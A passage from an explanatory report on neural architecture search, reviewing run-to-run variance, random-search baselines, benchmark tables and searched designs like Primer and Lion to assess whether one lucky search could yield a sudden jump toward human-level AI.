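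With noise of that size, the top score in a long search can greatly overstate how good the design is. If all 20,000 candidates in a run were equally good and the noise followed a normal distribution, the best score would still be about four points too high through luck alone. The error is usually smaller because real candidates aren't equally good, but it is the reason researchers retrain a handful of the best designs before choosing a winner.

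Noise does more damage in an evolutionary search because the search creates new designs from those that scored well. Aging evolution guards against this by scoring a design again each time it is copied. A score will be at least two standard deviations too high about 2.3% of the time, but this will happen twice in a row only about once in 1,900 attempts.

Real and colleagues tested this in an artificial search space where each candidate was a string of zeros and ones, scored by its fraction of zeros plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each search could score 10,000 strings. Aging made no difference on short strings but did better as the strings got longer. This is consistent with the relative size of the noise. In a string of 20 symbols, one correct change adds 0.05 to the score, five times the noise, while in a string of 1,000 it adds 0.001, a tenth of the noise. Real and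 colleagues treat the result as circumstantial evidence.

They also compared the two versions of evolution on small networks, in five combinations of search space and images. Aging gave significantly higher accuracy on average in all but one, which used very short runs. In the two largest spaces, every run with aging beat every run without it. The results of three full-scale runs, one with aging and two without, also favored aging, but so few runs are weak evidence.

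### Five runs from simple starting networks

In 2017, a team at Google repeated an evolutionary search five times on CIFAR-10 and reported how much the results varied. Each run kept a population of 1,000 networks, which 250 computers modified in parallel, with no human intervention after the start. All the networks started out trivially simple, with no convolutions. Each computer picked two networks at random, removed the one with the lower validation accuracy, and copied the other with one random change, such as inserting a convolution, altering the number of filters, or adding a connection that skipped some layers. The copy kept any of the parent's weights that still fitted, so training accumulated over the generations and the winner was fully trained by the end of the run.

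The best networks from the five runs had a mean test accuracy of 94.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The top one reached 94.6%, or 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the top run was about as good as expected from five tries.

Changing the method affected accuracy far more than changing the seed. When the workers chose at random which network to copy and which to remove, accuracy reached only 87.3%. That control ran for the same length of time but used about 1/450 of the computation, presumably because networks not selected for accuracy stay small and train quickly. Some of the gap may therefore come from the main runs' extra computation rather than from selection. In another control, the team kept selection but trained every copy from scratch, and accuracy reached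 92.2%, 1.9 points below the mean of the five main runs.

Wide ResNet, a network designed by hand, is the same distance above the mean, with an accuracy of 96.0%. It was inside the space that the 2017 search could explore, but none of the five runs found it. The runs reached similar accuracies, all well below that of the best design available to them. Similar results across runs are evidence of where a particular search tends to stop, but there can still be much better designs elsewhere in the space.

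### How populations get stuck

The team found that populations could become trapped at local optima. The extreme case is a population of two. Suppose any single change would make the better network worse, but some pair of changes would improve it. That network wins the comparison and produces a copy with one change. The copy is worse, so it loses the next comparison and disappears. This cycle repeats forever, so no copy survives long enough to receive a second change, and the search never reaches the better design.

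In a population of 1,000, a worker picks any given network in only one cycle out of 500, so an inferior copy survives for about 500 cycles, on average, before it is compared with another network. If the other network is even worse, the inferior copy reproduces, and its own copy may contain the missing change. A search can cross the two-change gap from the previous section in this way, which is why a bigger population helps.

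The experiments supported this reasoning. The team ran populations of different sizes for the same total time, with five runs at each size, and the larger populations reached higher accuracy. More training steps for each network also helped. A network can inherit its parent's weights and continue training without a design change, so with longer training at each step, fewer generations are spent only on finishing that training. The team could also free a stuck population by temporarily making random changes more frequent or by resetting all the weights, but both methods required a lot of computation.

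Larger searches can pass obstacles that stop smaller ones, which gives Ofer's scenario some support. That support is limited, because passing an obstacle doesn't show how much the search will improve afterwards. In the main experiment, five populations of 1,000 took separate routes and still finished within little more than a point of one another.

### Three search methods, five runs each

In 2018, Real and colleagues compared aging evolution, reinforcement learning and random search, running each method five times with 20,000 candidates per run. All three methods used the same code to build, train and score the networks. Evolution and reinforcement learning approached the same plateau, but evolution got halfway there in roughly half the time. Random search finished lower, though Real and colleagues acknowledge that it might match the others if it ran for a very long time.

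One method uses a controller that adjusts its probabilities and the other uses a population that copies and changes its members, yet both levelled off at a similar height. This suggests that the plateau depends more on the search space and the scoring method than on the path of any one run. If the path mattered a lot, the two methods would probably have ended at different heights.

The agreement may not extend to wider spaces, however. Real and colleagues also ran small-scale searches, on ordinary processors and grayscale images, in spaces that offered 19 operations instead of eight. The largest of these spaces combined results 15 times per cell instead of five. After 5,000 candidates, evolution led reinforcement learning in all five setups they tried, and its lead was clearest in the largest space. A space wide enough to contain human-level AI would presumably be far larger than any of these,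 so the choice of method might matter more there. That two methods reach the same plateau in a small space is poor evidence that they would do so in a much larger one.

Real and colleagues repeated the search many times in one of the small-scale settings, which gives rare evidence about the shape of the distribution. The results passed a standard test for normality. This counts only mildly against the heavy upper tail that Ofer would need, because each run's score was the mean accuracy of its 100 best networks, and averaging tends to hide a single exceptional network. The test also cannot detect an outcome too rare to have occurred in the sample.

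### Different designs with similar scores

Different searches can find different designs that perform about equally well. The reinforcement learning search of 2017 and the evolutionary search of 2018 explored the same space but produced different cells, NASNet-A and AmoebaNet-A. Networks built from them, with about three million weights each, had error rates of 3.41% and 3.34% on CIFAR-10. Real and colleagues also trained an AmoebaNet-A with nearly 90 million weights on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It classified 82.8% of them correctly, compared with 82.7% for a NASNet-A of similar size.

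Even the small remaining differences depend partly on the training recipe. When Liu and colleagues trained both cells with their own recipe, the order reversed, with an error of 2.83% for NASNet-A and 3.12% for AmoebaNet-A.

However, Real and colleagues noticed that all their experiments favored cells that pass many intermediate results straight to the output. In the final populations, the average number of such connections was three standard deviations above the number in random designs. They then trained networks with different numbers of these connections and confirmed that more connections gave higher accuracy.

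These results support Shah on one point, since the NASNet space has many top designs of almost equal quality and separate searches find different ones. If human-level designs were distributed similarly, many other designs would fall just short of human level. But people built the NASNet space from components that already worked, so it was likely to contain many decent designs, and its results are weak evidence about a space that nobody has explored.

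### When searches by gradient fail

Gradient-based searches take little enough compute to repeat, and their results vary more. Liu and colleagues found that the result of DARTS did not depend strongly on the random seed for image networks, but could for recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. They considered it particularly important to run several searches for recurrent networks and keep the best. Keeping the best run is sensible for anyone who wants a good network, but it makes the method look better than a typical run would. If final scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four runs is on average about one standard deviation above the mean.

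Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, found that DARTS could also fail outright. They built four smaller search spaces and tested DARTS in each on three image datasets. Three of the spaces were subsets of the original and should have been easier to search, but DARTS filled the cells with skip connections, which pass their input along unchanged and have no weights to train. The fourth space contained only a convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise. DARTS selected the noise for five of the eight operations in a cell.

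The validation error of the large search network kept falling while the designs extracted from it got worse, so the cause was not a failure to optimize. In a tiny space of 81 designs, all of which Zela and colleagues had trained beforehand, DARTS came close to the best design and then moved away from it after about 40 epochs. They traced the problem to curvature, meaning how steeply the validation loss rises when the numbers that describe the architecture change a little. The search ends by rounding those numbers to get a definite design, which can make the result much worse where the curvature is high. Across 24 designs from one of the spaces, curvature and test error had a correlation of 0.867.

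Zela and colleagues therefore stopped the search when the curvature had grown by more than about a third in five epochs, and returned the design from before the rise. The table gives some of their results as the mean and standard deviation of three runs. The results for street numbers use photographs from a public dataset called SVHN.

| Search space and images | Test error, standard DARTS | Test error, with early stopping |
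|---|---|---|
| Two preselected operations per connection, CIFAR-10 | 4.66 ± 0.71% | 3.05 ± 0.07% |
| Convolution, skip or no connection, CIFAR-10 | 4.12 ± 0.85% | 3.71 ± 1.14% |
| Convolution or noise, CIFAR-10 | 6.95 ± 0.18% | 4.17 ± 0.21% |
| Two preselected operations per connection, street numbers | 9.88 ± 5.50% | 2.80 ± 0.09% |

The last row has by far the largest spread. Its average error is nearly 10%, compared with 2.80% for a slightly modified search, so the spread comes from runs that failed badly rather than runs that did remarkably well. A lucky run here only avoids that failure, whereas Ofer's scenario requires a run that does far better than normal, successful runs.

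In the row with the noise operation, the three standard runs agreed closely and were all poor, with an error of 6.95 ± 0.18%. A different stopping rule cut the error to 4.17%, so the space contained better architectures than those runs found. More seeds would probably not have revealed this, because every run shared the same fault in the method. Ofer had allowed that a jump could come from a novelty in the search itself or from a lucky seed. This result suggests that a novelty is the more promising source, though the improvement here was an ordinary one of less than three percentage points.

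### What five runs can show

Five runs are enough to detect a large difference between two methods. If two methods were equally good, the chance that all five runs of one would beat all five runs of the other would be 1 in 252. Five runs also give a reasonably good estimate of an average. For the 2017 search, the 95% confidence interval for the mean accuracy is 93.6% to 94.6%, assuming a normal distribution.

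The five runs are much less informative about the spread. On the same assumption, the true standard deviation behind the measured 0.4 could be anything from about 0.24 to 1.15 points. This uncertainty affects the comparison with Wide ResNet, whose 96.0% is 4.75 measured standard deviations above the mean. If the 0.4 were exact, another run would have about one chance in a million of reaching 96.0%. Allowing for the error in estimating both the mean and the standard deviation from only five runs raises the chance to about 1 in 160. A distribution with a heavier upper tail than the normal would raise it further.

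It is possible to drop the assumption about the distribution altogether. If each run has a probability $p$ of some exceptional result, five runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^5$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with five misses, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^5 = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45.$$

An outcome that never appeared in five runs could thus have a probability of up to 45%. Thirty runs without it would lower that limit to 9.5%, and 299 would lower it to 1%. One run of aging evolution used 75,600 GPU-hours, so 299 such runs would need about 22.6 million GPU-hours.

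CIFAR-10 accuracy is also capped at 100%, so no run could have finished more than 5.9 points above the 2017 mean of 94.1%. A leap would still have been easy to see in the number of mistakes, because a network with 99% accuracy makes about a sixth as many as one with 94.1%. None of the five runs made such a leap. The low spread is therefore evidence against lucky runs being common, at least on a narrow task like this one, but it doesn't show whether they occur once in a hundred runs or once in a thousand.

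Ofer's scenario needs only one success, but that success has to be both rare and much harder to reach on a smaller budget. If luck depends on the seed alone, cheap searches should get lucky first, because people can afford more of them. One $1 billion run costs as much as 100 runs at $10 million. If every run of either size has a 1% chance, the large run succeeds 1% of the time, whereas at least one of the 100 small runs succeeds 63% of the time. Repeating a search at one fixed budget cannot test whether success is harder to reach on a smaller one.

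## How much a search gains over random choice

Repeated runs of a search may produce similarly good results because the search is good or because most designs in the space are good. Comparing the search with random choice helps to separate these explanations, but the result depends on what "random" means. Random sampling picks one design blindly, so its average result over many draws estimates how well the average design in the space performs. Random search keeps the best of many draws, which makes it a much harder baseline to beat.

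### Random search with an equal budget

Early papers compared their methods with only small random searches. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with one random design, and Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with the best of 24 random designs for images and the best of eight for text. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computation as DARTS and tried two ways of using it.

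The first method was early stopping. They trained every random design for one epoch, kept the top quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated this up to 300 epochs. This let them test more than 700 image designs in nine GPU-days. The second was weight sharing, as in ENAS but with random designs instead of the controller's choices. They used the shared weights to score thousands of designs, then trained only the best one in each trial from scratch. The text results below are perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

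| Method | Image error, CIFAR-10 | Text perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random search as Liu and colleagues ran it | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% (average of six runs: 2.92%) | 55.5 (second run: 56.5) |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |

The published DARTS error of 2.76% was about a sixth lower than the weak baseline, but only about 5% lower than the six-run average of random search with weight sharing. Li and Talwalkar tuned their random search, which helped it considerably. With the settings DARTS used, the winning image designs from random search averaged 3.45% error over four trials, and with the best settings they averaged 3.03%. It is unclear how much the DARTS settings had themselves been tuned.

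They also checked 12 papers that introduced new search methods at leading conferences and found that nobody could reproduce any of them exactly. Several didn't include code, and none included the random seeds.

### Against the average design

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used an easier baseline, designs drawn at random without any selection. They ran ENAS, DARTS and NAO, which learns to predict a design's accuracy from its description, with ten seeds each. They then trained the winning designs and ten random ones in the same way. On text, the random designs had an average perplexity of 60.1, better than DARTS (60.6) and NAO (62.0) and about level with ENAS (59.9). On images, the random designs averaged about 96.5% accuracy and the three searches between 96.6% and 96.9%.

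Yu and colleagues conclude that the searches do no better than random sampling. That is slightly too strong for images, where they found the advantage of ENAS and NAO statistically significant. The designs NAO chose made about 10% fewer errors than the random ones, which is still a small gain for a whole search.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) got a similar result in a broader comparison, *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, which tested eight search methods on five sets of images. For each combination, they ran eight searches and drew eight random designs from the same space, then trained all the designs with that method's own recipe. The designs found by search had higher average accuracy in 27 of the 40 combinations. The relative gain ranged from −3.4% to +2.9% and averaged only 0.14%. Just one method beat random choice on all five sets of images.

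To find out where the accuracy came from instead, Yang and colleagues varied one thing at a time in the space that DARTS uses.

| What changed | Effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| From the plainest training recipe to the fullest | more than 3 |
| From the worst to the best of 214 random designs | 1.38 |
| From the average design to the best method's designs | 0.69 |
| From the usual operations to a deliberately worse set | 0.18 |
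| From one random seed to another, same design | 0.13 on average |

The fullest recipe included heavier distortion of the training images, wider layers and 1,500 epochs of training. With it, the best of just eight random designs reached 98.15% accuracy, a quarter of a percentage point below the best published result at the time.

The 214 random designs averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The published DARTS result, 97.24%, is less than one standard deviation above that, so if the scores follow a normal distribution, about 18% of random designs would match or beat it. The average also varies between laboratories. The random designs of Yu and colleagues came from much the same space but averaged half a point less. This difference, presumably due to details of training, is about as large as the gains researchers were competing to achieve through search.

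### Networks with random wiring

People also decide how the parts of a network may connect, as in the fixed pattern of combinations in a NASNet cell. In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) dropped such rules and used three standard mathematical methods for generating random graphs. The most successful arranges 32 nodes in a ring, links each to the two nearest nodes on each side, and then redirects each link to a random node with probability 0.75. Every node adds up its inputs and applies the same small convolution, so the networks differ only in their wiring.

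They drew five networks from this recipe, trained them on ImageNet and reported the average accuracy, not the best. Among small networks of similar computational cost, the random ones averaged 74.7%. The designs found by search ranged from 72.5% to 75.7%. DARTS reached 73.1%, NASNet-A 74.0% and the best of three AmoebaNets 75.7%. The best network designed by hand reached 74.9%. At a larger size, the random networks reached 81.6%, behind AmoebaNet-A's 82.8%, but they used about two-thirds of the computation and less than half as many training epochs.

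Scores for networks from the same recipe usually had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points, while the average scores of different recipes were up to three points apart. Xie and colleagues had chosen the recipe and its one or two settings by trial and error. They conclude that people now design the process that generates networks instead of the networks themselves, and that this explains why elaborate searches so rarely beat random ones. For Ofer's scenario, these results are another sign that a new search space can matter more than a lucky seed. The differences between recipes came mostly from some being poor, though, since several scored within a point of the best.

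### Every design in a small space

Measuring how far a search falls short of the best available design requires training every design, not just a sample. In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained every cell that has at most five operations, of three kinds, and at most nine connections. They trained each cell three times at each of four lengths, from 4 to 108 epochs, and published the scores as a table. The training took more than 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning.

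Most of the more than 400,000 designs in the space score above 90% on CIFAR-10. The best averages 94.32%, and a cell modeled on ResNet, a network designed by hand, gets 93.12%. Yu and colleagues report a mean of 90.9% for the whole space and a standard deviation of 5.8 points. The best design is therefore only about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, whereas in a normal distribution the best of that many would be more than 4.5 above. The scores have a long tail of bad designs, and many designs are nearly equal at the top. For a search to find a design far better than the rest by luck, the distribution would need a heavy upper tail instead.

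The table also shows how much small changes to a design affect its accuracy. Replacing one 3-by-3 convolution with a 1-by-1 convolution lowers accuracy by 1.16 points on average, and replacing it with pooling lowers it by 1.99 points. Ying and colleagues also took long random walks through the space, making one small change at each step, and measured how well the score at one step predicted later scores. Nearby designs had similar scores, but by about six changes apart the similarity was indistinguishable from noise. Typical designs in this space are therefore not fragile, although an average can hide particular changes that greatly reduce accuracy.

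This smoothness can greatly reduce the number of trials a search needs. Eleven designs are statistically hard to tell apart from the best one, and a random draw hits one of these 12 about once in 50,000 tries, so random search would need about 35,000 draws for an even chance of finding one. But more than a third of the space lies within six changes of a top design, and in the encoding that Ying and colleagues used, each design has only 31 possible single changes. If every step toward a top design raised the score, a search that started six changes away and tested one change at a time would need at most $6 \times 31 = 186$ trials. This is a best case, because real searches also meet noise and local optima, but even a much slower search could need far fewer trials than random choice.

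Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, built a smaller table of scores for designs with five options on each of six connections ($5^6 = 15{,}625$ designs), covering three sets of images. Since looking up a score takes almost no time, they could repeat random search and aging evolution 500 times each. They ran both searches on CIFAR-10, then looked up the winning designs' scores on all three sets.

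| Average test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 93.70% | 71.04% | 44.57% |
| Aging evolution | 93.92% | 71.84% | 45.54% |
| Best design in the space | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% |

On each set, evolution closed about a third of the gap that random search left. The gain on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the spread between runs, which was 0.30 points for evolution and 0.36 for random search. If the results follow a normal distribution, one run of evolution would beat one run of random search only about two times in three. Neither average reached the ResNet cell's 93.97%, and people had designed that cell years earlier.

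So evolution can save many trials and still gain little accuracy, because the designs it reaches sooner are barely better than those random search has already found. Li and Talwalkar suggest measuring a search by how much more computation random search would need to do equally well. That would also be a better measure for the billion-dollar search, because the budget limits what any search can find.

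### How shared weights misrank designs

ENAS and DARTS were at a disadvantage in these comparisons because they score designs with shared weights, which may lower some scores more than others. One can test this by ranking the same designs with shared weights and again after training each separately. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree. It is the fraction of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

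Yu and colleagues trained all 32 designs in a tiny space of recurrent networks separately, ten times each. The ranking from shared weights had an average tau of about zero with the true ranking from separate training, ranging from −0.12 to 0.28 depending on the seed. In a typical run, shared weights ranked the sixth-best design first. Agreement was better for image cells but got worse as the space grew. Tau was 0.441 in a space of 91 designs and 0.195 in the full space of NAS-Bench-101, so shared weights put about 72% and 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for random guessing. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) also reports some agreement with the true ranking, but with large differences between runs and what looks like a hard limit.

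Part of the disagreement is unavoidable when designs are almost equally good. Yang and colleagues fully trained 32 designs twice, changing only the seed, and the two rankings had a tau of only 0.48. The method of training the shared weights also matters. Yu and colleagues mention a 2018 experiment in which a different procedure gave a strong correlation, though only on a small sample of designs.

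To measure the damage, they let ENAS and NAO look up true accuracies in NAS-Bench-101 in place of shared-weight scores. The average result of ENAS rose from 91.8% to 93.5%, and that of NAO from 92.6% to 93.1%. Yu and colleagues then worked out how likely the best of ten runs was to beat the best of ten random draws. If that best run finds the design ranked $r$ among $N$, all ten draws rank below it with probability

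$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right)^{10}.$$

For ENAS this probability rose from 7% to 90%, and for NAO from 62% to 92%. So the search strategies worked once they had accurate scores, and the earlier failures reflect problems with low-compute scoring more than with guided search. But ten random draws are easy to beat. NAO's best design ranked 3,543rd, and a random search of about 120 draws would do as well on average.

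Weight sharing can also fail badly. When Dong and Yang tested DARTS on NAS-Bench-201, it made every connection a skip connection, as it had for Zela and colleagues, and its designs classified only 54.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Dong and Yang caution that they used settings chosen for a different search space.

### Where guided search clearly wins

Some searches do beat random choice clearly. The strongest case so far is the 2017 evolution experiment, where selection by accuracy did far better than random selection but also used far more computation. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) describes a search for networks that label every pixel of an image. Its trained controller produced 20 designs that scored reliably higher than 20 random ones, both in the short training used during the search and in longer training afterwards. The short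 scores were also good guides to the longer ones, with rank correlations of 0.73 for the controller's designs and 0.90 for the random ones. (These are Spearman correlations, which tend to be higher than Kendall's tau for the same data.)

A theorem in *local search is state of the art for neural architecture search benchmarks* (2020) helps to explain when a guided search beats random choice. Local search is much more likely to end near the best design if neighboring designs usually have similar losses, and it needs fewer trials if each design has fewer neighbors. The theorem's predictions matched actual performance on the NAS-Bench-201 data fairly well. Shuffling the scores among the designs would remove the similarity between neighbors, and local search would then do no better than random choice.

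Defenders of search can also reply that the audits tested it in unfavorable spaces. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) calls random search an extremely strong baseline but adds that the spaces it sampled were already known to contain good designs. This reply is largely right. When the average design in a space scores 90.9% and the best 94.3%, no method can gain more than 3.4 points over the average. In a wide space of primitive parts, where nearly every random design is useless, guidance could help far more. The small gains measured here therefore don't limit what a search could do in the kind of space Ofer had in mind. They do show that people had already done most of the design work in the popular spaces, so the success of those searches is poor evidence that a search could manage without such help.

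### Counting the near-misses

The exhaustive tables are most relevant to the argument between Shah and Ofer because they can be used to count near-misses, the designs that score almost as well as the best. NAO's design that ranked 3,543rd scored 94.11%. The best design scored 94.32% according to Ying and colleagues, who averaged over three trainings, and 95.06% according to Yu and colleagues. By either figure, more than 3,500 designs score within one percentage point of the best. That is about 300 for each of the 12 top designs, which happens to be the ratio that Shah's objection needed in the harder case, where the large search is a long shot and the earlier search has a tenth of its budget.

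The match is partly a coincidence of choosing one point as the threshold, and nobody knows what gap in accuracy would correspond to the gap between almost-human and human-level AI. It is also unclear how the ratio would change in a wider search space. Each design would have more neighbors, which should raise the ratio, but without ready-made good parts, a larger share of changes might break a design, which would lower it.

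Later benchmarks have mostly extended the same approach. *NATS-Bench* (2020) adds a space in which layer sizes vary, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) describes another that reuses the NAS-Bench-101 results to test weight sharing. The two original tables are still in use, for instance as test problems in *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), a paper on Bayesian optimization. Both tables cover only small convolutional networks for images. Current language models are transformers, and training hundreds of thousands of them at full size to fill a similar table would cost far too much. For these models, researchers have to estimate the smoothness of the space and the number of near-misses from samples or from much smaller versions.

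## What automated search has contributed to the models in use

Designs found by automated search have also had to compete outside the benchmarks that researchers built to study search. They succeed there if they improve a model that people want to use and other developers then adopt them.

### Image classifiers

NASNet, the ImageNet network that Zoph and colleagues built from a cell found by automated search, was an early success. It matched or beat every result published by 2017. *SNAS* (2018), a paper on a search method that uses less compute, reports that the NASNet search took 1,800 GPU-days, slightly less than the figure Zoph and colleagues gave.

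In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) used search only to design a baseline network. They then enlarged it with their own rule, which increases the number of layers, layer width and image resolution together. The largest version reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet and was 8.4 times smaller and 6.1 times faster than the best earlier convolutional network. The same rule also improved ResNet and MobileNet, which people had designed, so search explains only part of EfficientNet's performance.

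*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reported a record accuracy of 91.1% with CoAtNet, a network that people had designed, after training it on billions of images. Automated search found Lion, the rule used to update the network's weights. Replacing the previous rule with Lion raised the accuracy from 90.9%.

### Searched changes to the transformer

Language models use the transformer, a design from 2017. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part computes a query, a key and a value for every word. The match between one word's query and another word's key determines how much of the second word's value the first word receives. The feed-forward part then transforms each word's numbers separately. In the original design, it uses a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

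*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes an evolutionary search that started from copies of the standard transformer and scored candidates on English–German translation. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of that search at up to $150,000, and describes a gradient-based search that cost about $1,250 per run and did slightly better in three out of four runs. The Evolved Transformer scored 29.8 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) compares this with 29.2 for a standard transformer and 29.7 for the best smaller network that a random search found within one large network.

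In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested the design in their own code, and even that small advantage disappeared. On English–German translation, the task used in the original search, it scored 26.58, against 26.62 for the standard transformer. It did better on a set of language-understanding tasks but much worse at summarizing news articles. They used the same training settings for every design, which may have disadvantaged this one.

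The search in *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) had much more freedom. It could rewrite the transformer's program line by line from basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, with no ready-made attention component. Most programs in such a space are useless, and 78% of random programs as long as the transformer's broke down numerically within five minutes of training. Searching from random programs proved infeasible, so the search had to start from copies of the human-designed transformer.

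So and colleagues used aging evolution, with a target of 24 TPU-hours of training per candidate. They cut the average to about 1.1 TPU-hours by dropping weak candidates early and shortening the training. They tried about 25,000 candidates, which took roughly 27,500 TPU-hours, and retrained the best 100 to choose a winner.

Two of the winning model's many changes accounted for most of the gain. One squares the output of ReLU. The other adds a small convolution after the queries, keys and values, which mixes the numbers for each word with those for the two words before it. Some of the other changes, such as multiplying an intermediate result by −1.12, had no effect, and one generally made the model worse.

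With 537 million weights, Primer needed 4.2 times less computation than T5, an older transformer, to reach the same quality. The saving was smaller against a transformer with the best known human improvements, which needed twice as much computation as Primer. With 1.9 billion weights, Primer matched a transformer similar to a small GPT-3 with a third of the computation. So and colleagues caution that comparisons at a fixed size can exaggerate the saving, because a model that has trained for a long time improves very slowly, and a slightly better design can catch up in a fraction of the time.

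When they chose the best model size for each budget, loss followed a power law in training computation $c$. Suppose that a new design needs $b$ times less computation to reach any given loss. Then

$$\ell_{\text{old}} = a\,c^{-k} \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_{\text{new}} = a\,(bc)^{-k} = (a\,b^{-k})\,c^{-k}.$$

David So and colleagues found that Primer and the standard transformers follow roughly parallel straight lines on a graph of loss against training compute with logarithmic axes. In the range they tested, the searched design is therefore equivalent to multiplying the compute budget by a roughly fixed factor, $b$. If $b$ is 2, a laboratory could get the same benefit by training the old design with twice as much compute. To produce a discontinuity, a search would have to find a design with an enormous $b$ or a steeper slope.

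Neither of Primer's main changes became standard, although NVIDIA has used squared ReLU in several of its Nemotron models. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard design, common to the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, that uses SwiGLU in its feed-forward part. A small part of this design came from automated search, because SwiGLU combines a gate that people designed with Swish, an activation function found by a search in 2017. The gate seems to matter more. In the tests by Narang and colleagues, Swish alone gave a slightly higher loss than ReLU (1.847 against 1.838), while adding a gate lowered the loss to 1.803 with ReLU and 1.789 with Swish.

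### A searched training rule

Lion came from a search over optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights. Chen and colleagues used an evolutionary search to build programs of any length from 45 mathematical functions, starting from AdamW, the standard optimizer. Each mutation inserted a line, deleted one or altered one of its inputs. Good programs were so rare that a random search of more than two million programs found none that performed nearly as well as AdamW. The evolutionary search clearly beat random search, even when random search had four times the computation. Defenders of guided search had expected it to do well in this kind of space.

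The whole search took about 3,000 TPU-days. The winning program still contained unnecessary steps, including an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine, which the researchers removed by hand. What remained was short:

$$u = \operatorname{sign}\big(\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g\big), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w), \qquad m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)\,g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, $m$ a running average of past gradients, $\eta$ the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of a small pull of the weights towards zero. By default, $\beta_1$ is 0.9 and $\beta_2$ is 0.99. The sign function keeps only the direction, so apart from the pull towards zero, every weight moves by the same amount at each step. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

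On images, Lion raised accuracy by up to two percentage points and cut the computation for some training by up to a factor of five. On two small text datasets, it trained medium-sized models about 1.5 times as fast as AdamW. It made no difference to perplexity when models of up to 7.5 billion weights were trained on 1.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), though average scores on other language tasks rose slightly. Google adopted Lion for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* still calls AdamW and a similar human-made rule the standard for most networks.

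Each search run scored programs on tasks that took under 20 minutes on one chip, though the programs were intended for tasks that could be more than 10,000 times larger. At some point in a run, results on larger tasks would start to get worse while scores on the small ones kept rising. This happened early in half of 50 runs, but some lasted much longer before it did, and those tended to produce programs that worked better on larger tasks. This is better evidence for Ofer's lucky run than the image searches gave, although the best program found was only a moderately better optimizer.

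### Cheaper versions of trained models

Recent searches over language models have mostly started from a trained model and looked for one that behaves similarly but takes less compute or memory to run. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how NVIDIA did this with a model of 120 billion weights. The original model is a mixture of experts. It has many alternative feed-forward parts and uses only a few of them for each token, so about 12 billion weights are active at a time. NVIDIA wanted a version that would fit in 24 gigabytes of memory, about as much as a high-end consumer graphics card has.

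1. Convert the memory limit into a target number of weights, $b$. This depends on how many bits store each weight, how long the texts are and how many requests the model handles at once.
2. Reorder the parts of the original model, without changing its output, so that a mask can switch some of them off.
3. Add a small trainable component, the router, whose parameters $\psi$ determine which parts the mask leaves on.
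4. Train the router and the remaining weights $\theta$ together, with two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta, \psi) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{budget}}(\psi;\, b)$$

The distillation loss measures how much the smaller model's predictions differ from the original's. The budget loss pushes the smaller model's size towards $b$. Both losses adjust the router, but only the distillation loss adjusts the weights. As in DARTS, gradient descent changes the architecture and the weights in the same process, but here it starts from a finished model and trains the smaller one to imitate it.

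The result has 74 billion weights, about 9 billion of them active at a time. At roughly two bits per weight, it takes up around 20 gigabytes, while the original would need about 30.

NVIDIA's earlier method, described in *Puzzle* (2024), has the same purpose. It produced Nemotron-51B, which kept over 96% of the original model's accuracy on texts of 16,000 tokens despite being trained on texts only half as long. In another case, the search had to find a version of Llama-3.1-405B that responded 1.5 times as fast and fit on a single machine with eight GPUs. Another version of the method turned Nemotron-H-56B into a model for a consumer graphics card.

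Jet-Nemotron (2025) used PostNAS ("post neural architecture search"), which starts with a trained model, keeps its feed-forward parts, and searches for more efficient attention layers. *LLMForge* (2026) searches for language models that suit the hardware of small devices.

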